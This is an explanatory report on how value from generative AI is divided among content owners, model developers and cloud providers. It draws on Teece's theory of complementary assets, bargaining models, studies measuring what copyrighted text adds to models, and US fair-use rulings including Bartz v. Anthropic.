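# Who captures the value of generative AI: content owners, model developers or cloud providers

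## Value capture and the theory of complementary assets

No one party owns everything needed to build and sell generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. Authors, publishers, record labels and forum operators hold rights in much of its training material. Other companies design the chips and run the data centers, others build the models, and a larger number turn the models into products. How these parties divide the proceeds is at issue in lawsuits, licensing negotiations and the prices investors pay for shares in AI companies. Economists have studied the same question for older technologies, from medical scanners to mobile phones, and one of their main tools is the theory of complementary assets.

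The chain of production has five links.

| Link | What it supplies | Who stands there |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Text, images, music, film, code and data | Authors, publishers, record labels, forums |
| Chips and cloud | Processors and data centers for training and running models | Nvidia (chip design), TSMC (chip manufacture), Amazon, Microsoft and Google (cloud) |
| Model | The trained system itself, such as GPT-4 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta |
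| Application | A product that people can use, such as ChatGPT | The same companies, plus many software firms |
| Customer | Payment, and feedback from use | Consumers, businesses, public bodies |

A *content owner*, or rights holder, is anyone with rights in the material at the top of the table. A *model developer* is a company that trains general-purpose AI models, and the developers with the most advanced models are called frontier labs. A *cloud provider* rents out the data centers on which developers train and run models, and often resells the models as well. One company can fill several of these roles. Google, for example, rents out computing power, trains the Gemini models and sells applications that run on them. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, an institution that serves central banks, found large US firms operating in every layer of the supply chain, according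 to Central Banking's *US firms dominate entire AI supply chains*.

### Creating value and capturing it

A technology creates value when it is worth more to its users than it costs to supply. *Value capture* is the share of that value that a party keeps as profit or payment. Suppliers can capture little of the value they create. In the late 1990s, telecom companies expanded the capacity of their networks 186,000-fold in seven years. Prices crashed, investors lost roughly $2 trillion in market value, and the gains went mainly to the businesses that used the cables. Narayanan and Kapur's *Up the Stack* compares this with railroads, electricity and aviation and concludes that companies that build infrastructure rarely keep the value they create. Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar blames regulation for the low returns of the railroad, power and telecom companies, so the history alone does not settle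 what will happen to AI.

Investors in the frontier labs are betting that it will turn out differently. OpenAI's March 2026 financing valued the company at $852 billion, when its revenue was about $2 billion a month. Anthropic's financing in May valued it at $965 billion, when its annualized revenue was more than $47 billion. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculated how much revenue would justify those valuations. If investors require a return of 15 percent a year and the companies eventually keep a quarter of their revenue as cash, the two need $2.79 trillion of combined annual revenue by the tenth year. With a required return of 10 percent and a cash margin of 40 percent, they need $733 billion. In the first case, about three quarters of the value comes from cash that arrives after year ten. To justify the valuations, the companies would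 therefore have to both grow and defend their position against rivals, suppliers and customers.

### Teece's argument

The theory comes from David Teece, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, who published "Profiting from Technological Innovation" in *Research Policy* in December 1986. By 1999 it was the journal's most cited paper, according to Teece's own list of *Publications*. Teece wanted to explain why firms that bring a new product to market first often lose to those that follow. Royal Crown introduced the first diet cola, but Coca-Cola and Pepsi quickly erased its advantage. Bowmar introduced the pocket calculator and went out of business. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the paper, Teece explained such cases by the appropriability regime, the dominant design and complementary assets.

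The *appropriability regime* is how well law, secrecy or difficulty of copying protects an innovation from imitators. The formula for Coca-Cola syrup has a tight regime. The simplex algorithm, a mathematical procedure for finding the best plan under a set of constraints, has a loose one because anyone who reads it can use it. Teece thought most patents offered little protection, because rivals can often design around them at modest cost. Written instructions are easier to copy than know-how that one person has to show another. In Teece's account, tight regimes are the exception, and most innovators have to protect themselves through business strategy.

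The *dominant design* is the version of a product on which an industry settles, as the car industry did on the Model T and aviation on the Douglas DC-3. Before that, firms compete on design, produce in small volumes, and have little reason to buy specialized machinery. Afterwards they compete on price, and scale and low production costs become important. A pioneer can therefore do the hard scientific work and still end up with a design the industry does not adopt. The British manufacturer de Havilland put its Comet jet into airline service before Boeing had the 707, but the Comet had technical and commercial flaws, and the company did not even come second.

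*Complementary assets* are whatever a firm needs besides the innovation itself to turn it into a product people pay for, such as factories, distribution, marketing or repair. Teece sorted them by who depends on whom:

- A *generic* asset serves many purposes and needs no tailoring. Running shoes come out of fairly ordinary factories, with special molds for the soles.
- A *specialized* asset involves dependence in one direction only. Container shipping needs trucks more than trucks need containers, since a truck can go back to a flatbed at low cost.
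- A *cospecialized* asset and the innovation each lose much of their value without the other. Mazda's rotary engine needed its own repair facilities, and those facilities needed the rotary engine.

When the industry has settled on a design and the appropriability regime is loose, many firms can make the product. The technology no longer gives anyone an edge, and success depends on the terms on which each firm can get the assets it needs. Firms can rent generic assets from many suppliers. Specialized assets are harder to get, because building them takes investment that a firm cannot recover if the venture fails. Few firms will have made that investment, and those that have can set the terms, so an imitator with the right assets can earn more than the inventor. If such an asset is also a *bottleneck*, an input or outlet that others need and cannot readily replace, its owner can extract profit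 from inventor and imitator alike. Teece argued that in the extreme case, where established firms have a complete monopoly over the specialized assets and the inventor has no real protection, all of the profit could go to the established firms.

An inventor with tight protection who needs only generic complementary assets can license the technology, as Universal Oil Products did with its petroleum refining processes. If protection is loose and the assets are specialized, the inventor should own them, or buy a minority stake if cash is short. Contracting for them is risky because the partner may learn the technology and become a competitor who is better placed to sell it. Strong, lasting protection changes this advice because it gives the inventor time to get the design right and build the assets it lacks.

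### EMI and the CT scanner

Teece's main case is the CT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body. In the late 1960s Godfrey Hounsfield, a senior research engineer at the British company EMI, displayed a scan of a pig's brain. EMI, which sold products ranging from phonograph records to electronics, launched the scanner in the United States in 1973 and did well at first.

EMI's scanner was far more sophisticated than the equipment hospitals normally had, so buyers needed training and a great deal of servicing. EMI had no organization for this, could not easily hire one, and was slow to see that it mattered. General Electric and another competitor, Technicare, had one, along with experience in selling medical equipment and a reputation for reliability. Patents gave EMI only limited protection. Courts eventually upheld some of its claims, but once the scanner was on sale a capable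 rival could take it apart and copy the essentials. GE began taking orders in 1976. Technicare had passed EMI by 1978, and GE soon passed Technicare. In October 1979 Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize for the invention. That same year the collapse of the scanner business led to EMI's takeover by another British company, Thorn Electrical Industries, which later sold the scanner operation to GE. EMI kept receiving royalties, but most of the profit went to other companies.

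This fits the theory closely, with a loose regime, specialized assets in sales and service, and imitators who already owned them. It is still not a clean experiment. In 1977 the Carter administration began to require approval for spending on big-ticket items like scanners, which cut the market severely just as the new competitors arrived. Teece also thought that EMI could probably have saved itself by a partnership with a company like Siemens, so the outcome owed something to bad judgment as well as to a bad position. (Retellings tend to smooth this out. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Going Headless?*, put Siemens next to GE among the firms better placed to profit from the scanner, with no word of the partnership that EMI never sought.)

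The companion case is the IBM PC of 1981, which was a huge success despite its modest engineering. Its designers had a year to finish it and used mostly standard parts. IBM's name guaranteed service and shelf space, and the company published enough technical information for outsiders to develop products for the machine. IBM estimated that at least 3,000 hardware and software products were available for it by mid-1983. Clones were already taking business from IBM when Teece wrote, but the PC still counted as a major success for the owner of complementary assets.

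### What Teece revised for digital industries

In *Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy*, Teece (2018) returned to the PC some thirty years later and found different winners. He noted that most parts of a PC had come to earn almost no profit, except Microsoft's operating system and the microprocessor, where Intel led. IBM had bought both from outside suppliers. The 1986 argument mostly concerned a single innovation in one product at a given time, while the 2018 paper dealt with whole systems of products in which the bottleneck can move.

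The main example is the mobile phone industry, which took in about $3.26 trillion in 2014. Network operators had the largest share, around $1.01 trillion. Yet they lost out in the early smartphone years in the United States, because they had to rebuild their networks with every generation of technology while competing fiercely on price. For several years most of the profit went to Apple and Google, whose operating systems were the bottlenecks. A company can therefore have high revenue and capture little value, so cloud providers' sales alone don't show how much value they capture. Owning a bottleneck does not guarantee a high price either. The British firm ARM licenses designs used in nearly every smartphone processor, but it has kept its royalties fairly low because its customers are under price pressure themselves.

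The 2018 essay also distinguished several kinds of complementarity, two of which bear on AI. In technological complementarity, an innovation yields its full benefit only after somebody has created or re-engineered another technology, as electricity needed motors that fitted onto machines. The nineteenth-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot described the other kind. If two firms each have a monopoly over an input that a product requires, each sets its price to maximize its own profit. The combined price can end up so high that the two firms together earn less than a single owner of both inputs would, and consumers pay more. Teece doubted that this matters much in practice, because markets rarely stay stable for long enough. That doubt would be harder to defend for a developer that needed separate permission from thousands of rights holders than in the textbook case of two firms.

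The largest revision concerns *enabling technologies*, which keep improving and give rise to further inventions in many industries. Teece named AI as one. Their inventors typically keep a tiny fraction of the value, even with good legal protection. Pilkington, a family-owned British glassmaker, introduced the float process for making flat glass in 1959. By 1974 the process had cut production costs by about 75 percent compared with the older method. Pilkington's patents were strong, but it could not build plants all over the world, so it licensed the process widely for 6 percent of revenues, and manufacturers and consumers got most of the benefit. The more uses a technology has, the less credibly its inventor can threaten to enter every market alone. An enabling technology also tends to reach the final buyer inside someone else's product, and the seller of that product keeps part of the value.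 In the mobile industry, similarly, about 1.2 percent of revenue goes to core communications technology. The essay also argues for stronger patents, which is a reason for some caution about its examples, but the Pilkington case does counter the impression left by the 1986 paper that tight protection is nearly always enough.

### Two ways to apply the theory to generative AI

The theory starts from an innovator, and in generative AI there are two candidates for the part.

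Analyses of generative AI usually treat the model developer as the innovator. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj do so in *Old Moats for New Models*, where training data is one of six complementary assets that a developer needs. They expected that neither patents nor secrecy would keep capable rivals out for long, and that the firms controlling the complementary assets would dominate. Newcomers would be left to build applications on those firms' models, much as small software companies build for phones. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), developers probably own no intellectual property rights in either their models or the output. Some also give up secrecy by releasing *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters are public, so that anyone with the hardware can run and change them.

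If the developer is the innovator, profit should shift toward whoever owns the scarcest asset, but the sources disagree about whether computing power is scarce. Hydari and Muzaffar classed it as generic, since anyone can rent it. Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, called it the most significant bottleneck in the chain. Both views can be right because they apply to different buyers. A firm that sells accounting software rents small quantities from any of several clouds. A frontier developer needs far more, and few suppliers can provide it. Meta, for example, planned to have 350,000 Nvidia processors by the end of 2024, worth about $10 billion at retail. The OECD likewise found the foundation model market fairly dynamic and saw more danger of entrenched incumbents in hardware and data.

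Content, on this view, is one of several inputs, and its owners earn according to how hard it is to replace. Developers need text, but they can do without almost any given page of it, and some of it, such as the old books in Project Gutenberg, is in the public domain. Copyright can strengthen the owners' position. *Fair use* is the US copyright doctrine that permits some copying without a license, and judges weigh four factors to decide whether it applies. If it covers training, developers pay little for published material beyond the cost of collecting and cleaning it. If it does not, a news archive or music catalog with no close substitute becomes a specialized asset whose owner can refuse to license it. Azoulay and colleagues noted that only well-funded developers might then be able to assemble enough licensed data. Payments to authors could end up protecting the largest labs from smaller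 rivals.

The innovator could also be the author or publisher. The innovation is then the book, article or song, and the developer exploits it with assets the author lacks, namely data centers, engineers and hundreds of millions of users. Copyright and the ease of digital copying make up the appropriability regime. If the law requires a license and several developers want the work, the author is in the position of Universal Oil Products and can earn well without owning any chips. If the law does not require a license, the author is in EMI's position but with worse prospects, because EMI could have looked for a partner or built a service network, while hardly any novelist can build a frontier lab. Teece argued that inventors who capture too little value will invest too little. Here that would mean less new writing and music in the long run, and so less for developers to train on.

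This second application stretches the theory. Teece himself says the 1986 paper dealt with new products and left out "creative output". GE's scanner also took EMI's customers, whereas a model trained on a novel does not necessarily sell anyone a replacement for it. The parallel is much closer when a chatbot answers a question that would otherwise have sent the reader to a publisher's page. A model also draws on millions of works, so no single author contributes as much to it as EMI did to GE's scanner. Pilkington's experience suggests caution even about the favorable case, because a secure right to charge does not by itself produce a large share of the value.

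Whether the developer or the author is treated as the innovator matters partly because it changes which amounts to compare. If the developer is the innovator, the natural comparison is between what a lab pays for content and what it pays for computing power. If the author is the innovator, it is between what the lab pays for content and what the author loses. Both views can apply at once, since a frontier lab may resemble GE in its dealings with a newspaper and EMI in its dealings with a cloud provider.

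Neither application of the theory determines a price. The theory can identify which party has the stronger bargaining position, but how much that party can charge depends on what each side would have if negotiations failed. Teece considered basing the framework on formal bargaining models but decided against it, because such models treat the situation as fixed, while an innovator may have time to acquire the assets it lacks.

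## How bargaining sets the price of content

A newspaper and a model developer will agree on a price for the newspaper's archive only if the deal makes both better off. A party's *outside option* is what it gets if the talks fail. The newspaper's is the income it earns by keeping the archive to itself, and the developer's is the model it can build from other material. The archive's *marginal contribution* is how much more that model would be worth if the developer also trained it on the archive.

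In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for predicting the deal. Nash's solution is the price that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. Suppose a model earns *W* with the archive and *X* without it, and the newspaper would have *d* if the talks failed. The price *p* then maximizes (*W* − *p* − *X*)(*p* − *d*), which gives

*p* = (*W* − *X* + *d*) / 2

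If a developer earns 1,000 with a newspaper's archive and 990 without it, and licensing would cost the newspaper 2 in lost subscriptions, the price is (10 + 2) / 2 = 6. This price splits the gain from the deal equally. If the developer's revenue doubled and the archive still added 10, the price would stay at 6. The equal split assumes that the two sides are equally good at bargaining, know each other's numbers and care only about the expected amount of money.

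A large total for all training text is a poor guide to what any one owner will receive. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that paying the writers of training text for their work would cost billions of dollars, even at low wages. No author can use that total as leverage, because a developer that loses one author's text still has everyone else's.

### Ten archives and one developer

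Suppose a developer needs text from 10 archives of similar quality, and a model that uses *n* of them is worth V(n) = 100(1 − 0.5^n) after all costs except licensing fees. The model is worth 50 with one archive, 75 with two and 87.5 with three. Each archive adds half as much value as the one before, because much of its text is also in the others. The tenth raises the model's value from 99.80 to 99.90. The archives lose nothing by licensing, so their outside option is zero.

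If each archive bargains alone, the developer would lose V(10) − V(9), or about 0.098, by doing without any one of them. The developer and the archive split this equally, so each archive gets 0.049, and all ten together get about 0.5. This result assumes that if talks with one archive fail, the other nine deals stand unchanged. Each archive is therefore paid as if it were the last to sign.

If the ten archives bargain as one, the developer's alternative to a deal is having no archives. The gain from a deal is V(10) − V(0) = 99.9, and the archives get half of it, about 50. This assumes that no archive signs separately, which is hard to ensure because a developer with no archives would gain 50 from signing just one. An archive that defected during a boycott could ask for half of that, 25, which is five times its share of the joint deal.

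The *Shapley value* gives an answer in between. Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician and economist, proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group produces. It averages each party's marginal contribution over every order in which the parties could join. The developer counts as a party here, since the archives produce no model without it, which makes 11 parties. The developer is equally likely to arrive in any position, with anything from 0 to 10 archives ahead of it. If *k* archives are already there, its arrival adds V(k), because they were worth nothing until then. Its average contribution is

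(V(0) + V(1) + … + V(10)) / 11 = 900.1 / 11 = 81.8

The archives get the remaining 18.1, or 1.8 each.

| How the archives are paid | Each archive | All ten | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bargains alone | 0.05 | 0.5 | 99.4 |
| Shapley value | 1.8 | 18.1 | 81.8 |
| All bargain as one | 5.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Ordinary bargaining can lead to the Shapley value, which is usually a standard of fairness that an arbitrator might apply. Suppose one archive is worth 50 to a developer and two are worth 75. With fixed deals, each archive gets half of the 25 it adds to the other, or 12.5. Suppose instead that each archive can reopen its contract if the other walks away. The developer would then have to split 50 equally with the remaining archive, keeping 25. If both archives sign at price *p*, the developer keeps 75 − 2*p*, and its gain over 25 must equal each archive's gain, *p*. That makes *p*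 about 16.7, which is the Shapley value. So owners do better under short contracts that they can renegotiate when a rival drops out than under long fixed ones.

These results depend on the archives overlapping. If the model were worthless unless all ten signed, each archive's marginal contribution would be the full 99.9. Each could claim half of that, so their claims would total about 500, five times the amount available. This is an extreme version of the problem Cournot described, and here the developer too would prefer a single seller.

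### When one side has more power

An equal split overstates what owners get if only a few developers are buying. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that a single AI company offers each creator a price per unit of effort, and the creator then decides how hard to work. An effort of *h* costs the creator *ch*²/2, so a creator offered price *p* chooses *h* = *p*/*c*. If the creator's work overlaps with nobody else's, each unit of effort adds one unit to the company's revenue. The company's profit is then *h* − *ph* = *h* − *ch*², which is highest at *h* = 1/(2*c*). For society the payment is only a transfer, so the total gain is *h* − *ch*²/2, which is highest at *h* = 1/*c*. A creator of original work therefore puts in half the effort that is best for society.

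Creators who follow common trends fall short of the socially best effort by less, about 21 percent in a large market made up only of them. Further effort from them soon adds little value, so when the company cuts back, the next unit becomes more valuable, which limits the cut. Dai and colleagues call the difference an "originality penalty". It measures effort against the social best, so an original creator may still earn more than an imitator. As a remedy, they propose an intermediary that negotiates for all creators and pays them by contribution, though they assume that it knows everyone's costs and has no interests of its own.

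A creator who can withdraw her data has some bargaining power even when nobody pays for it. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform like Shutterstock, which sells human-made pictures alongside pictures from an AI system it trains on them. Two creators, one better than the other, can leave and take their data with them. If the platform pays nothing for data, it must keep the weaker creator's sales high enough that she stays. If it must share AI revenue with the creators who contribute data, it can raise the price of human-made pictures until the weaker creator sells none, and she still stays and supplies training data. The AI is equally good and equally expensive in both cases. Both creators earn more when the platform pays for data, but consumers are worse off.

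The result depends on the assumptions that the platform's AI earns nothing without the creators' work and that a creator who leaves takes the data with her. Both are plausible for a stock photo site that needs a steady flow of new pictures, but they fit a frontier lab poorly, since it already has copies of most of what it wants and can use other text.

### The threat of a lawsuit

A developer that can't agree on a license can build its model without the work, or use the work without permission and risk a lawsuit, as Meta did. According to Publishers Weekly, a book-industry trade magazine, Meta's license negotiations stalled in spring 2023, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approved the use of unlicensed material instead. Court documents show that Meta expected its generative AI products to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years. The expected revenue gave rights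 holders no leverage as long as Meta could get the books for free.

The expected result of a lawsuit limits the license prices that a content owner and a developer will accept. Suppose a fair use defense has a 60 percent chance of success, a court would award 3,000 per work if it fails, and each side would spend 200 on the case. An owner who sues can expect to gain 0.4 × 3,000 − 200 = 1,000 and will not settle for less. The developer can expect to lose 0.4 × 3,000 + 200 = 1,400 and will not pay more. Any license price between 1,000 and 1,400 is better for both than going to court. The range is 400 wide because each side saves 200 in legal costs, and splitting those savings equally gives a price of 1,200.

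This assumes that both sides agree on the odds. If the owner gives fair use a 50 percent chance, it will want at least 1,300. If the developer thinks the chance is 70 percent, it will offer at most 1,100, and they will end up in court. With these figures, a disagreement of more than about 13 percentage points rules out a deal. Disagreements that large are plausible. Dai and colleagues point out that two judges in the same California district reached different results on very similar facts in cases against Anthropic and Meta. The 200 in legal costs is realistic only if thousands of owners share one case, since a copyright suit costs far more than a single book could recover.

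The price of 1,200 does not depend on what the work contributed, so a bestseller and a forgotten manual would get the same. This makes sense for past copying, because the developer can no longer avoid the liability by leaving the work out. Before training, the developer can still leave it out. If a work would add only 100 to the model's value, the developer will not risk 1,400 to use it, and an owner who asked for 1,000 would get nothing. The two would have to settle on a price between 0 and 100. Owners of ordinary works can therefore expect more for past use than for future use.

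The legal option also depends on how a developer gets its copies. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the US has so far been permissive towards training if the output does not replace the work, but strict about unlawful acquisition. In July 2026, a court gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of a claim over pirated books. If that reading of the US position holds, a developer can buy a book and scan it, so a publisher cannot charge much more for a training license than buying and scanning would cost. Owners of material that is not sold by the copy, such as a private database, do not face this limit.

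### What models lose without copyrighted work

Several groups of researchers have tried to measure marginal contribution by training or testing models with and without particular material.

*Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) tested how much a model knows about a book when it has had access to the full text. The study used Books3, a collection of about 196,000 pirated books that a programmer had put online for training language models. Jia and Nagaraj took 100 short passages from each of 12,916 books, about half of them in Books3, hid a name in each passage and asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to supply it. Pirates may favor books that people quote a lot anyway, which could bias a direct comparison of the two groups, so Jia and Nagaraj relied on publication year. It strongly affects whether a book is in Books3, where books from the early 2010s are heavily overrepresented,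 but should not otherwise affect how well a model does.

Inclusion in Books3 raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 2.3 points for GPT-4o. These models got 11 or 12 percent of the names right on average, so the relative gains were 23 and 21 percent. Claude, Gemini and a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters gained 7 to 9 percent, while a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had no measurable gain. Less popular books, as measured by the number of Goodreads reviews, benefited more. The effect was negative for books with over 1,000 reviews, which Jia and Nagaraj found puzzling. Among the other books, they think the benefit shrinks with popularity because summaries, reviews and quotations substitute for much of the full text.

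In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, Matthew Sag attributed the result to the method and to a very narrow definition of performance. Sag is a legal scholar whom Dai and colleagues list among those who defend training as fair use, while Jia and Nagaraj used research credits from OpenAI for some of the tests. Sag has a point about the definition, and Jia and Nagaraj themselves call the test narrow. Hardly any customer pays a chatbot to fill in names from novels, so a 23 percent gain on this test is not a 23 percent gain in value. The method also has a weakness, because a book from 2022 had less time to collect reviews and quotations online before developers gathered their data. Controls for popularity address part of that problem. The results are better evidence that obscure works are harder to replace than they are of any work's value.

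de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, looked at general ability. Norwegian rights holders had demanded compensation for the use of their texts, and the culture ministry asked the National Library for data on which to base a scheme. With the owners' consent, the team trained 17 models of 7 billion parameters each on different mixtures and scored them on 28 tasks, such as summarizing, translating and answering questions. The model that had all the protected books and newspapers scored 6.73 percent better on average than a base model without them. Fiction lowered the average by 1.40 percent, though it made the models' writing more varied, and few of the tasks rewarded good storytelling.

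Their figures for newspapers and nonfiction books show the overlap between sources directly:

| Added to the base model | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Nonfiction books | 3.22% |
| Newspapers | 6.37% |
| Both | 6.52% |

Adding the nonfiction books to a model that already had the newspapers gained only 0.15 points, while adding the newspapers to a model that already had the books gained 3.30. If the two groups of owners bargained separately, they could claim contributions totaling 3.45 points, about half of what their texts achieved together. Under the Shapley value, newspapers would receive credit for about 4.8 points and books for about 1.7. These numbers are rough because the models with added texts also had extra training that the base model did not get, and a difference of 0.15 may be noise.

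After seeing the Norwegian project's results, some rights holders asked for a new interpretation of the agreements covering their texts, so the team could not publish the models as planned. It removed about a billion words of newspaper text and trained replacements, which performed on par with the originals.

The Common Pile tests whether developers can do without protected text. Kandpal and colleagues collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, including research papers, government documents, old books, computer code and wikis. They trained two models of 7 billion parameters, the first on 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the second on 2 trillion. On more than half of the benchmarks, the first beat earlier models that had the same computing budget but used unlicensed text. The second was competitive with Meta's Llama 2. Both did well on science and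 code, but the first lagged on some tests of everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues suspect this is because openly licensed text contains few personal blogs, tutorials or pages about hobbies and sports.

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, removed websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, which made up 8 percent of their training text. Their 1.5-billion-parameter models averaged 42.5 on ten general benchmarks when trained on the full text and 42.8 when trained without those sites. When they also removed 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6. The models trained on filtered text did worse on medicine, where large publishers had opted out, and on facts from tables and lists. News was easy to replace because other sites republish it. In the unfiltered text, 0.354 percent of documents shared a run of fifty words with the *New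 York Times* website. After the filtering, 0.267 percent did, so about three quarters of the overlap remained even though the newspaper had opted out.

A small test points the other way. In *Stacked from One* (2026), a paper about models that can take in longer texts, models that continued their training without Books3 were worse at predicting text than models that had it. The paper attributes this to professional authors writing clearer and better organized text than most of the web. This again is evidence about a whole category of work, not any one book in it.

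### Whether the results hold for frontier models

None of these groups retrained a frontier model. Jia and Nagaraj considered that prohibitively expensive, and the commercial models they tested are now several generations old. Conclusions about larger models have to come from trends, which do not all point in the same direction.

Larger models memorize more of their training data. In the name test, the small Llama showed no benefit from Books3, while the large one did. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that 1.2 percent of Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* could be extracted from the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and 5.5 percent from the version with 70 billion, though some other books showed little or no difference. Tests on small models may therefore understate what a single obscure work contributes to a frontier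 model.

For general ability, the trend weakens the owners' bargaining position. Protected texts made very little difference when de la Rosa and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, a model already trained mainly on English, instead of from scratch. More data may bring diminishing returns, or Mistral may already have seen similar material, but the team could not tell which. The advantage from protected texts also shrank after further training on following instructions, a stage that every commercial model goes through.

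Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources of free text up to 16 times to reach 2 trillion tokens. Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba, trained on 36 trillion tokens and beat theirs on most benchmarks. So the finding that a developer can do without almost any one publisher probably holds for frontier models, but the finding that it can do without all protected text probably does not. For the ten archives, this means V(10) − V(9) is close to zero but V(10) − V(0) is large, which is when owners have most to gain from bargaining together.

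### Royalties by Shapley value

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose paying owners a royalty based on the Shapley value each time a model produces something. For a given picture or text, they compare models trained on every possible combination of the owners' data. A combination scores higher if its model is more likely to produce the same output. The score of a combination *S* for output *x* is log(p_S(x) / p_0(x)), where p_S(x) is the probability that its model produces *x* and p_0(x) is the probability for a model trained only on public domain data. Each owner's Shapley value is the average amount by which adding that owner's data raises the score. The royalty is proportional to this value, and negative values count as zero. One of the team, Boaz Barak, was also working at OpenAI by the time of publication.

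The Shapley value is the only rule that pays out exactly the total, pays equal contributors equally, pays nothing to those who add nothing, and adds up the payments for two separate uses. A simpler method, *leave-one-out*, pays each owner for the loss that removing their data alone would cause. Suppose two owners hold identical texts, and a model is worth 60 with either or both. Leave-one-out gives each owner zero because the other copy is still there, while the Shapley value gives each 30.

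In small trials, the method credited the sources one would expect. Wang and colleagues trained an image model on paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, and the largest shares went to the artist whose style the output resembled. When they asked a model trained on four other brands' logos for a Coca-Cola logo, the method gave the four owners nearly equal shares. They count this as a success because no owner got an unfair advantage. But it also shows a drawback of paying by ratio, since owners who contributed almost nothing would still split the whole royalty.

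The formula does not determine how much of the revenue goes to owners as a group. Wang and colleagues suggest treating the developer as a party without whom nothing gets made, which gave the ten archives about 18 percent. If the developer were left out, the archives would divide all 99.9 percent.

Computing the shares is the main obstacle. Ten owners form 1,024 combinations, and 20 form more than a million. Training a single 7-billion-parameter model from scratch took the Norwegian team about 50,000 hours of processor time, so an exact calculation for ten owners, with a model for every combination, would take about 51 million hours at that modest size. Wang and colleagues point to shortcuts, such as sampling some of the combinations, estimating shares from a fraction of the sales, or tracking contributions during a single training run. They expect the scheme to work best with a handful of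 large owners, because very small owners' shares would be tiny and noisy. Simpler measurements of individual works are also slow. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) mentions researchers who spent more than a year of processor time testing Llama models on about 0.1 percent of the works in Books3.

Owners could also game the formula. If one of the two owners who hold identical texts and get 30 each registered a second copy under another name, three equal claimants would get 20 each, and that owner would collect 40. Wang and colleagues assume that owners are honest and leave the problem to later work. For owners who cannot be found or do not want to negotiate, they suggest only combining the scheme with methods that keep a model from producing infringing output.

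## What courts have decided about training on copyrighted work

The price of a license depends partly on each side's odds in court, which are hard to judge. Few US judges have ruled on fair use in AI training, and two who reached the same result gave conflicting reasons. The first appeals court to take up the question did so in a case about a search engine that did not generate text.

### The four factors

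Section 107 of the US Copyright Act tells judges to weigh four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use. Copying for profit counts against the defendant. A *transformative* use, which puts the work to a new purpose or gives it a new meaning, counts in the defendant's favor.
2. The nature of the work. Fiction gets more protection than factual writing.
3. How much the defendant took, compared with the whole work and with what the purpose required.
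4. The effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

The fair use statute assigns no weights to its four factors, and the defendant bears the burden of proof. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), about a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court held that the more transformative a use is, the less the other factors count against it. It also told judges to ask what would happen to the market if many people did what the defendant did. In *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Court made the first factor, the purpose and character of the use, harder for defendants to win. Magazines had used both Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince and the photograph it was based on to illustrate stories about him, and the Court held that the portrait's new look did not make up for this shared purpose.

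In training cases, the first three fair use factors are much the same for every novelist, since developers copy whole books by all of them for the same reason. The fourth, market harm, varies from owner to owner and depends on which losses a judge counts. If a judge counts only sales lost to products that replace the work, most novelists have no case. Counting lost training fees gives a claim to nearly everyone with something to license, while counting competition from machine-written books helps authors in crowded genres more than famous ones. Only owners who can show harm can credibly threaten to sue over training, so the fourth factor largely decides who has bargaining power.

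### Bartz v. Anthropic

Authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in 2024 over the books it had collected for its Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites, according to the law blog IP Update. Later it also bought print books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It put the downloads and scans into a permanent "central library" and picked books from there for training.

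In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California ruled separately on training Claude and on scanning print books. He held that training was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative". The authors had not alleged that Claude gave its users copies of their books, so nothing replaced the originals. They did complain that Claude would help people write competing books. Alsup answered that teaching schoolchildren to write well has the same effect, and that copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition. He held that scanning was also fair use, because each digital copy replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had bought and then destroyed.

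Alsup ruled that Anthropic's pirated library was not fair use. He doubted that any later purpose could excuse such copies, and called piracy of books that were otherwise available "inherently, irredeemably infringing" in a passage reproduced by the litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025). But he based his ruling on the fact that Anthropic had kept pirated books even after deciding never to train on them again. The order therefore leaves open whether fair use would protect a developer that downloads a pirated book, trains on it and deletes it at once.

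The Copyright Alliance, an advocacy group for rights holders, welcomed the piracy ruling but attacked the rest. Its *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* argues that Alsup glossed over the fourth factor. The complaint has some force, because Alsup dismissed the competition argument with the comparison to schoolchildren and did not consider how many books a model can produce.

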